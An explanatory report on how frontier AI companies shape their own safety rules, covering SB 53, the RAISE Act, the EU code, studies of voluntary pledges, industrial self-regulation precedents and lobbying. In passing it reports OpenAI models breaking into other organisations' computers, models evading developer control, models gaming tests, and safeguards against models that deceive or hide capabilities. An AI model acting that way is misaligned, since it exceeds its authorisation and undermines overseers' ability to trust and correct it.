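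SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer sets and assesses its danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to serious incidents. The framework must also cover the risks of using a model inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control.

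The company chooses the content within these topics, and no official approves its thresholds or tests. It must describe how it uses outside assessors, but SB 53 doesn't require it to hire any. It may also rewrite its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

To a large extent, SB 53 fits the criticism that AI companies write their own rules. A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its safety framework, but may face no fine if it loosens the framework first and then does the same thing. However, the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company raised its hacking threshold and told the public that the danger was negligible, while its own tests suggested otherwise, California's attorney general could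 sue over the statement even if the company had followed its framework. This limits what a company can do by rewriting its framework, although an outsider might never learn what the tests had found.

The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover, and it is trivial for OpenAI or Google. The prospect of a public lawsuit probably matters more to these companies.

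The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have found that a developer broke this law even if it had fully followed its own framework. Fines would have run up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

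Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended act follows SB 53 closely. It drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours against California's usual 15 days, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Partly because of lobbying, New York replaced a standard set in law with one that companies largely write themselves.

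### The European code

The European Union started with a legal duty that does not depend on any company's document. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning those large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. This duty is too general for engineers to put directly into practice, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the detail. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it meets the duty.

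Companies contributed to the code, but independent experts wrote it. Nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society commented on three drafts between November 2024 and the spring of 2025, and model developers had separate workshops with the drafters. The experts published the final text in July 2025, and the European Commission and the member states then had to judge whether it was adequate.

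The second draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third moved it to a list of risks that companies might consider, which suited developers but angered rights groups. The final text partly reversed this change. Signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also search for others, including risks to fundamental rights, and assess any that they find to be systemic. This partial move back from the industry's position makes it unlikely that companies simply dictated the result.

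Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the European code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A year later, Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted the less demanding American accord, which Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. A company that refuses to sign the European code must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that it has dealt with the same risks.

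Companies that sign the code still write many of their own rules. Each defines its own risk tiers, chooses its own tests and says what level of risk it considers acceptable. The code calls for independent outside evaluators, but a company can skip them if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. But the company must justify its choices to the EU AI Office, which receives its framework and a report on each model. If the AI Office disagrees, the Commission has legal powers to act.

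The table applies the three arrangements to OpenAI's framework.

| If OpenAI wanted to ... | September accord | California's SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop tracking hacking | It would break a promise, at no legal cost | Probably unlawful, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks | Contrary to the code, which names cyberattacks |
| leave out persuasion | Allowed | Allowed | Contrary to the code, which names harmful manipulation |
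| raise its hacking threshold | Allowed | Allowed, with a published justification within 30 days | Allowed only if OpenAI can justify the remaining risk to the AI Office |
| release a model above the threshold without the promised safeguards | It would break a promise, at no legal cost | A fine of up to $1 million | The Commission could investigate and fine it |

The third row matters most, because a company under commercial pressure is more likely to adjust a threshold than to abandon a category of danger. The claim that companies write their own rules on thresholds is completely true under the accord and largely true in California. It is false in the EU, at least on paper, because someone outside the company can reject the new threshold.

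### How company practice becomes law

Even a law that starts with an independent standard can end up deferring to companies. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of a law comes from inside the organisations it is supposed to govern.

Edelman developed the idea from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but said little about what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by writing anti-discrimination policies and setting up complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to one another as protection against lawsuits, and they became standard. Judges also needed a way to decide what counted as compliance, and they began to treat the policies as evidence of it. Edelman and several colleagues studied 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965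 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such policies without examining whether they worked.

As with information capture, nobody has to intend the result. A company with an impressive procedure and a bad record may win in court even if the employers were sincere and the judges impartial.

Company safety frameworks have also become legal requirements, so far mainly through legislatures. Developers invented the frameworks in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish them. SB 53 made them compulsory in California, and the RAISE Act copied SB 53. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would codify recent and pending state laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). If Congress agreed, the frameworks would become a national requirement about four years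 after AI companies designed them for themselves.

The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. SB 53 requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Six companies could therefore agree on a practice, include it in their frameworks, and later cite the consensus as evidence that they had behaved reasonably.

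None of this makes the practices bad. Requiring what the most careful companies already do is a normal and often useful way to make law, because the careless ones then have to catch up. The danger is that following the practices can become a substitute for being safe.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. These staff were mostly limited to setting up processes, such as release reviews and standard documentation, and had little authority over the products themselves. They could get a product changed when they presented the change as a matter of regulation or product quality, but other concerns were usually not acted on. The paper also cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found the same pattern in privacy work, where extensive documentation satisfied the rules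 but gave users weak protection.

The interviewees worked on ethics in general, and safety teams at frontier developers may have more power. But the study is directly relevant to the accord's second commitment, an internal team that makes sure problems get fixed. A company can form such a team by 31 December, but its members may not be able to delay a profitable release, and under the accord they can appeal only to their own board.

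The same interviews lend some support to laws like SB 53, because ethics staff had most success when they could invoke regulation. Even a law that only obliges a company to follow its own framework may therefore strengthen the position of employees who want to follow it, though only on matters the framework covers.

### What companies know

The best reply to the criticism that AI companies write their own safety rules is that nobody else could write them as well. A developer's engineers have watched the model throughout its training, so they know which safeguards slow it down, which tests it has learned to pass without having the underlying skill, and which strange behaviours have appeared recently. A legislator would probably choose a bad test of a model's hacking ability.

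Trump made a cruder version of this argument when he defended the accord. According to Duball, he told reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", which he called "very complex". That complexity does not rule out outside scrutiny. CAISI and UK AISI already test frontier models and have found flaws that developers then fixed, and the accord itself calls for an outside auditor.

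The better version of the argument has merit, but it supports a narrower conclusion than its defenders want. Setting a danger threshold requires a factual judgement about how much a model would help someone attack, for example, a hospital's computers. It also requires a value judgement about how much extra risk of such an attack the public should accept in exchange for a better model. The company's engineers know most about the factual question, but they have no special knowledge of the value question, and their employer profits if more risk is accepted. So it makes sense for companies to design most of the tests, but much less sense for them to have the final say on which results are acceptable.

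In practice the two judgements are hard to separate. To overrule a threshold, an official has to understand the tests well enough to know what a score means, and will often have to ask the company. This is another example of information capture, and the EU's arrangement is as vulnerable to it as any other. If the AI Office had the power to reject a threshold but lacked the expertise to question it, companies would in effect be writing their own rules.

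The other common reply is that fixed rules age quickly. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had helped make a House task force's AI recommendations "obsolete". Companies can change their own documents in a week. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord's clause about models that hack into systems in unintended ways followed a run of incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had happened only two months before the accord.

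Some rules become outdated much faster than others. A required score on a particular test might last a few months, and a threshold based on computing power perhaps a few years. A definition of the harm to avoid can last far longer. SB 53, which California enacted ten months before the Hugging Face break-in, required developers to address the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model would get around its developer's controls. The legislature could cover that kind of danger without predicting the incident. However, it left each company to decide how much of that danger was too much, which may have been a mistake.

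As with testing agreements, the flexibility that lets a company act on safety concerns also lets it loosen its rules or disregard warnings. The day before the accord, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, although no law required it to. A day later, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had disregarded staff warnings about security several months before the company's models broke into other organisations' computers.

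Some critics accept that companies must play a large part in drafting the rules and ask only that others take part too. In June 2026, AI executives offered the G7 governments a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the governments to accept if officials and civil society groups joined the process and the results were enforceable. The European code already works roughly this way, but it is too early to say how well, because the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

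## Do AI companies keep voluntary promises?

Several research groups have tried to find out whether AI companies write good safety rules for themselves and follow them. None of these groups can see inside the companies, so the scores they give mostly reflect what the companies choose to publish.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft, share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images.

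Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that follow the original wording. The promise to protect weights, for example, became three questions: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point for each indicator it met, according to documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team settled the remaining cases.

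The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92 percent. Companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically, which inflated the average, but the eight that made them still averaged 84 percent. All 16 companies also reported what their models can do, which customers want to know anyway. The lowest average, 17 percent, was for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety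 Institute.

A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no published evidence. With one exception, the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences to people who might attack them. Some of the companies that scored zero on weights also hardly develop models at all. The scores therefore don't prove that companies keep the promises that help them sell products and neglect the others, though this may be true. Scores can also be too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although, as Wang and colleagues note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

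We also can't tell from the study whether the promises changed what companies did. If OpenAI was already hiring outside experts to attack its models before 2023, it would have earned those points even without the White House commitments.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. The September accord's deadline for hiring an auditor comes close to this, but its promise of "minimum internal standards" does not.

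### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

Publication is easy to check, and many companies failed to publish. Four more companies had joined the original 16 by November 2025, when, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework. One of them was the French company Mistral, which still had none in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral has objected to outside ratings of its safety on the grounds that its models are open, so the businesses that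 use them can add the controls they need. That is an argument about who should be responsible for safety, and it doesn't explain why Mistral promised a document and did not publish it. (Mistral has also signed the European code, which requires it to give a framework to the EU AI Office, so one may exist that the public hasn't seen.)

The companies that did publish frameworks technically kept that promise, but many of the frameworks commit them to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Low scores are partly to be expected, because aviation has had decades to develop its practices. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on each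 criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the companies could have done much better by adopting practices already in use among them. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so a company can keep its promise without taking those steps.

Companies have also weakened commitments by revising their frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64 percent of significant changes, someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would not learn that the specific commitment had become stronger or weaker. The figure falls to 30 percent if mentioning the general kind of commitment affected counts as disclosure. Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. In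 nine cases, a company replaced a document with a different text without giving it a new version number.

There is reason for some caution about these numbers. An AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of it, and no second person coded the changes independently. The count also gives a trivial loosening the same weight as the loss of a promise to pause. Still, the gap between 64 and 30 percent depends on a definition that readers can judge for themselves, and even the lower figure means that companies did not mention nearly a third of significant changes at all.

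### The AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The grades are a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises, because they reflect how good a company's practices are, whether or not it promised them. DeepSeek, for example, could not have received its F for breaking the Seoul commitments, because it never signed them. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true. The institute lists Anthropic as having "substantially implemented" its safety framework because Anthropic said so in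 the survey.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its graders share its concerns. A less worried panel might have given higher grades.

The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. All four had signed the Seoul commitments. This finding depends much less on the graders' opinions than others in the Index.

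### Two disputed promises

Anthropic's pledge was probably the best known of these. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, including the decision to consider a pause. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations alone. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it no longer "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

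Anthropic was open about the change. According to Zhu, it has published a marked-up copy of every revision since version 2.2, which is more than any other developer does. Its reasoning also has some merit, because the public may be no safer if the most careful company stops and the others carry on. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and a promise to stop at a danger point matters most when rivals are pressing ahead. The Seoul clause on not developing or deploying a model makes no exception for what rivals do, though Anthropic could still satisfy it because each company sets its own thresholds.

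Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. Because of these conditions, neither company is likely to have to keep this promise soon.

Anthropic could have kept its pledge and accepted the consequences if it ever had to pause, so the claim by Thomas, a Harvard law student who wants an industry body with legal powers, that competition left it "no choice" is too strong. The episode does support the weaker claim that promises that could put a company at a disadvantage are hard to keep when rivals haven't made them. Stelling and colleagues found that, under their frameworks, several companies measure the risk of their own models relative to their competitors' models, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking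 a rule.

The other dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026 and the first it classified as "High" for hacking ability. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on such models in case they deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If that is true, OpenAI may have broken the law as well as a promise, because SB 53 had required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January.

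OpenAI answered that the safeguards were needed only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

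If OpenAI's reading is right, the exemption depends on whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy, which OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI may still have been correct about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it resolved both an unclear rule and an uncertain measurement in its own favour. It published its interpretation of the rule only when it released the model, so nobody could object beforehand.

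None of this proves a violation, and a representative of California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewording the sentence a week earlier, which SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, head of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

### What happened in the chemical industry

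For AI, nobody has yet compared companies that made safety promises with similar companies that didn't. Researchers have done this for the chemical industry.

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public did not distinguish much between chemical companies, and by 1990 only 14 percent of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30 percent a decade earlier. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company should cut. Each member set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association. The association could expel a member for persistent violations, but never did.

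The chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care program works much like AI companies' safety frameworks. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the program had reduced pollution, using the reports that US federal law requires factories to file on how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. They collected reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies, and weighted each chemical by how toxic it is. Because larger factories pollute more and some products are dirtier to make, they estimated how much pollution to expect from a factory of a given size in a given line of business. They counted a factory as dirty for its type if it released more than this.

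Companies that joined Responsible Care already tended to be dirtier than their competitors. After joining, they did not clean up faster than non-members. In the simpler analyses they cleaned up more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. So there is decent evidence that the programme did not make its members clean up faster, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

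Over roughly the same period, the whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half. A member of Responsible Care could have credited the programme for large cuts in its own pollution, and only the comparison with non-members would have revealed the mistake. An AI company that cites its improved testing since 2023 as proof that voluntary commitments work could be making the same mistake.

The study's models explain little of the variation between companies, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members did, which would have made them look dirtier. The study also did not measure accidents, which Responsible Care may have reduced. The program may also have helped by drawing attention to non-members, who improved faster after 1990 than before.

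King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. A company with a bad record could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and do little, because outsiders could no longer easily tell it from a careful company. Antitrust law also limited how far the association could punish its members, since competitors generally may not act together against one another. By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

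### Why nuclear power did better

Defenders of self-regulation usually cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies created after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO assesses how safely its members run their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied it in detail, judged that it greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government regulator that can close a plant. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox were writing, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. A plant manager who ignored INPO therefore risked losing the plant's income, whereas a chemical company that ignored Responsible Care risked only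 embarrassment at a meeting.

Nuclear companies also had less reason to cut corners, because government regulation limited competition between them. A company that spent an extra month on repairs did not have to fear losing customers to a rival.

Reactor operators also share the cost of one another's failures. According to Thomas, private insurers offer only $500 million of cover per policy, less than the cover on a single airliner. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, all operators must contribute if an accident at any one plant costs more than its private insurance covers. An accident could also turn the public and the government against every plant. Each company therefore has a financial reason to want the worst-run plant in the country to improve.

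Insurance should not get too much credit. Thomas notes that insurers and the regulator were both in place before Three Mile Island and did not prevent it. It is also hard to say how much INPO contributed to the later improvement, because the accident changed the whole industry at once and left no group of non-members for comparison. The case shows that self-regulation can work alongside a strong regulator, but it is weak evidence that self-regulation can replace one.

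### Which of these conditions hold in AI

| Condition | Nuclear power | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Yes | No, about 180 | Yes |
| Limited competition | Yes | No | No |
| A regulator that can punish companies for failures | Yes | Not for breaking the codes | In the EU and, with small fines, in California |
| Checks by outsiders | Yes | No | Some, mostly with the company's consent |
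| One company's failure hurts the others | Yes, including financially | Yes, through reputation | Probably, through reputation and new laws |

Frontier AI has only a few companies, an advantage that also helped INPO. Half a dozen chief executives can meet in one room, and their companies can keep track of one another more easily than 180 chemical companies could.

Competition is the largest difference between AI and nuclear power. Besides Anthropic's change of policy, Thomas reports that OpenAI responded to competition by cutting the time it spends testing models before release. Under these conditions, companies will probably keep a safety promise that takes a day to fulfill, but not one that takes three months. Agreements between companies could help, but antitrust law may be an obstacle, as it was for the chemical association.

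AI companies share this risk too, but it is harder to rely on. After a disaster with one company's model, legislators might impose strict rules on every developer, which gives careful companies a reason to worry about careless ones. But Responsible Care also began with a shared reputation, and King and Lenox observe that an industry can protect its reputation by changing what people think of a problem without fixing it. Fishermen who overfish eventually run out of fish, whatever the public thinks of them, while an AI company may neglect safety for years without suffering for it.

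Andrew King later summarised the research in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, concluding that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation. In the United States, that threat now comes mostly from the states, since the president has promised not to support guardrails. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them, which has not happened at the federal level.

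AI also lacks the kind of data that showed Responsible Care was achieving little despite its excellent publicity. Two business professors could show this because the law required every chemical factory to report its emissions. No American law makes every AI developer publish how often its models evade their controls or how many weeks it spent testing each one. Until one does, outsiders will find it hard to tell a company that keeps its promises from one that only says it does.

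## How do AI companies influence lawmakers and regulators?

A legislature could make AI developers publish the kind of data that exposed the failings of Responsible Care, or require much more. AI companies have several ways to influence what the legislature decides. Suppose a member of Congress drafts a bill that would give outside testers 60 days with every frontier model before its release. A company that dislikes the bill could convince her colleagues that some other AI problem is more urgent. Its lobbyists could get the 60 days cut to ten. It could also hire the aide drafting the bill, fund research that casts doubt on such tests, assure her committee that ten days is plenty, or pay for advertisements against her at the next election.

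Wei and colleagues asked interviewees which channels of influence mattered most in American AI policy. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13, influence over academics in ten, and control over what officials know in nine. The status of industry experts and executives came up in seven, as did influence over the media. Only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were already important.

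These numbers measure what experts believed, not how much each channel changed policy. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some of their answers. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, so none could describe a current influence campaign from the inside. The interviews took place in early 2024, before AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on elections, so the low ranking of donations is now out of date.

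### Setting the agenda

Agenda-setting influences which issues lawmakers consider before there is a bill to debate. If Congress spends the year on deepfakes, the 60-day rule may never get a vote. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies holding workshops that taught policymakers which harms to worry about, and steering debates into technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage. A former congressional staffer compared such debates to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

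Companies also regularly told policymakers that regulation would cost America its lead over China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling safety oversight and winning the AI race. Abiri thinks this belief is mistaken because a race without safeguards endangers everyone in it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, likewise describes an aggressive campaign to portray AI regulation as an enemy of innovation. But many people in national security worry about China independently of AI companies, so the argument's popularity is weak evidence of the companies' influence.

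*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety research can influence the agenda too. The paper borrows legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technology that helps a company avoid existing law and technology that helps it change future law. End-to-end encryption is an example of the first kind. It protects users' messages, but it also leaves the company with no readable messages to hand over when a regulator or the police ask for them.

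Yew and Judge's main example of companies changing future law is the testing of AI models. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety frameworks, but describe the science of testing as too "nascent" to support detailed legislation. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science was too new for this. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the same argument about SB 1047 in 2024, writing that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies and governments then pay for more research on testing. According to Yew and Judge, this research makes the voluntary frameworks look more credible and binding rules less necessary.

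The two claims about testing are compatible, since a test can be good enough to make a company take precautions but too unreliable to justify a fine. Immature tests are a reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but they don't show that the law shouldn't require testing. The 60-day bill, for example, could let the testers choose their own methods.

Yew and Judge do not claim that safety techniques fail or that companies use them insincerely. They mostly document what companies said, and offer little evidence that a legislature changed its mind as a result. Their clearest example of a changed rule comes from Europe. In 2021 Google asked the EU to clarify that the AI Act did not apply to open-source software, and the final act exempts much of it. Others also wanted this exemption, so it is hard to say how much Google's request mattered.

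### Lobbying and hiring

From January to March 2026, eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent a combined $20 million on federal lobbying, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). That total covers all their federal lobbying, not only their lobbying on AI. According to an older count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them.

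Much of this lobbying takes place at private meetings and dinners. One interviewee said that elected officials "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. A lobbyist who cannot stop the 60-day rule can still ask for a narrower definition of a frontier model, so that the rule covers two companies instead of six. Interviewees said that companies had tried this in Europe by pushing for a higher computing-power threshold.

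Trade associations let a company oppose a rule without attaching its name. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Other interviewees thought the largest members have the most say over what an association does. Policymakers may then mistake the position of a few large companies for an industry consensus.

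Lobbyists may also tell the bill's author something she needs to know, such as that 60 days of testing would delay urgent security repairs to a model. But because their job is to find the rule's drawbacks, she will hear about every drawback and much less about the benefits.

Companies also hire the people who write the rules. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for a policy job at Microsoft. When Schumer held his first forum on AI in 2023, Microsoft was the only company with two representatives there. The hire may have helped, but Microsoft was also one of the largest AI companies and might have had two seats anyway. The prospect of a job could also influence aides who never leave, because an aide who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to antagonise it.

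The experts disagreed about how serious the problem was in 2024. Some thought it was minor, while others expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret, because companies would value the people who wrote them. But experience in industry doesn't always make officials more lenient. Gold reports that Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and later advised CAISI, sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of controlling AI will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

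### Research and evidence

Many academics who study large models depend on AI companies for money or computing power. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants for research on testing models, and Meta has funded university work on the same subject. This funding can affect a rule even if researchers report every result honestly. If nobody pays for a study of whether testers find more dangers in 60 days than in ten, lawmakers will have no such study to cite. Companies can also give money to academics who already agree with them, as a former congressional staffer pointed out to Wei and colleagues. But some useful safety research would probably not happen without industry money.

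Another worry is that companies could dominate the evidence that reaches regulators. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described this form of information capture in 2010. She thought well-resourced companies could gain an advantage by submitting huge amounts of technical material.

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in the comments that US agencies invite from the public. They collected 40 dockets on AI, the files an agency opens for a proposed rule or a request for information. The dockets contained 13,698 comments from companies, universities, advocacy groups and individuals. The researchers removed duplicates, very short comments and some others, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had annotated by hand.

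In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, advocacy and other civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and universities 2.4 times as many. Businesses cited mostly websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

Businesses cited their own work in about half of their comments, a rate not reliably different from that of other groups. Just 38 organisations produced 55 percent of all self-citations. Of these, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

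This is good evidence against the idea that companies bury agencies in technical documents, at least in public comments. It is weaker evidence about how much regulators depend on what companies know. A developer can claim, without citing anything, that its own tests found no serious danger, and an agency that cannot repeat the tests has to trust the claim. A comment with few citations may even leave the agency more dependent on the company, because it gives the agency less to check.

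The business category also covers companies of all kinds, so the average may not describe frontier developers. Trade associations cited legal sources over three times as often as businesses did, and some firms may leave that work to them. Tran and colleagues go too far when they call civil society groups "honest brokers" for citing many kinds of sources. The data do not record what each comment argued for, and an advocacy group can cite fifty sources in support of one position.

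It is also unclear how much public comments affect final rules. Tran and colleagues could not measure their effect because many of the dockets have not led to a rule. Research on comments about other subjects is mixed. Some studies find that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. A study of 854 federal rules found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment.

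Companies can also influence officials by withholding information. For example, OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. The lawmaker who wrote the 60-day bill would like to know how many dangers a developer's past tests missed, but usually only the developer can tell her.

### Campaign money

Election spending is the channel of influence that has changed most since the 2024 interviews. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. According to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by 3 November 2026, $50.2 million of it to help Democrats. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) gives a larger figure, over $180 million, which counts donations from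 AI companies, executives and investors to political groups, including some that do not disclose their donors.

Two rival networks dominate federal campaign spending on AI. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

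Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. This condition may matter less than it seems to, because if Anthropic's money pays for the non-profit's other work, more of the money from donors who set no such condition can go to elections.

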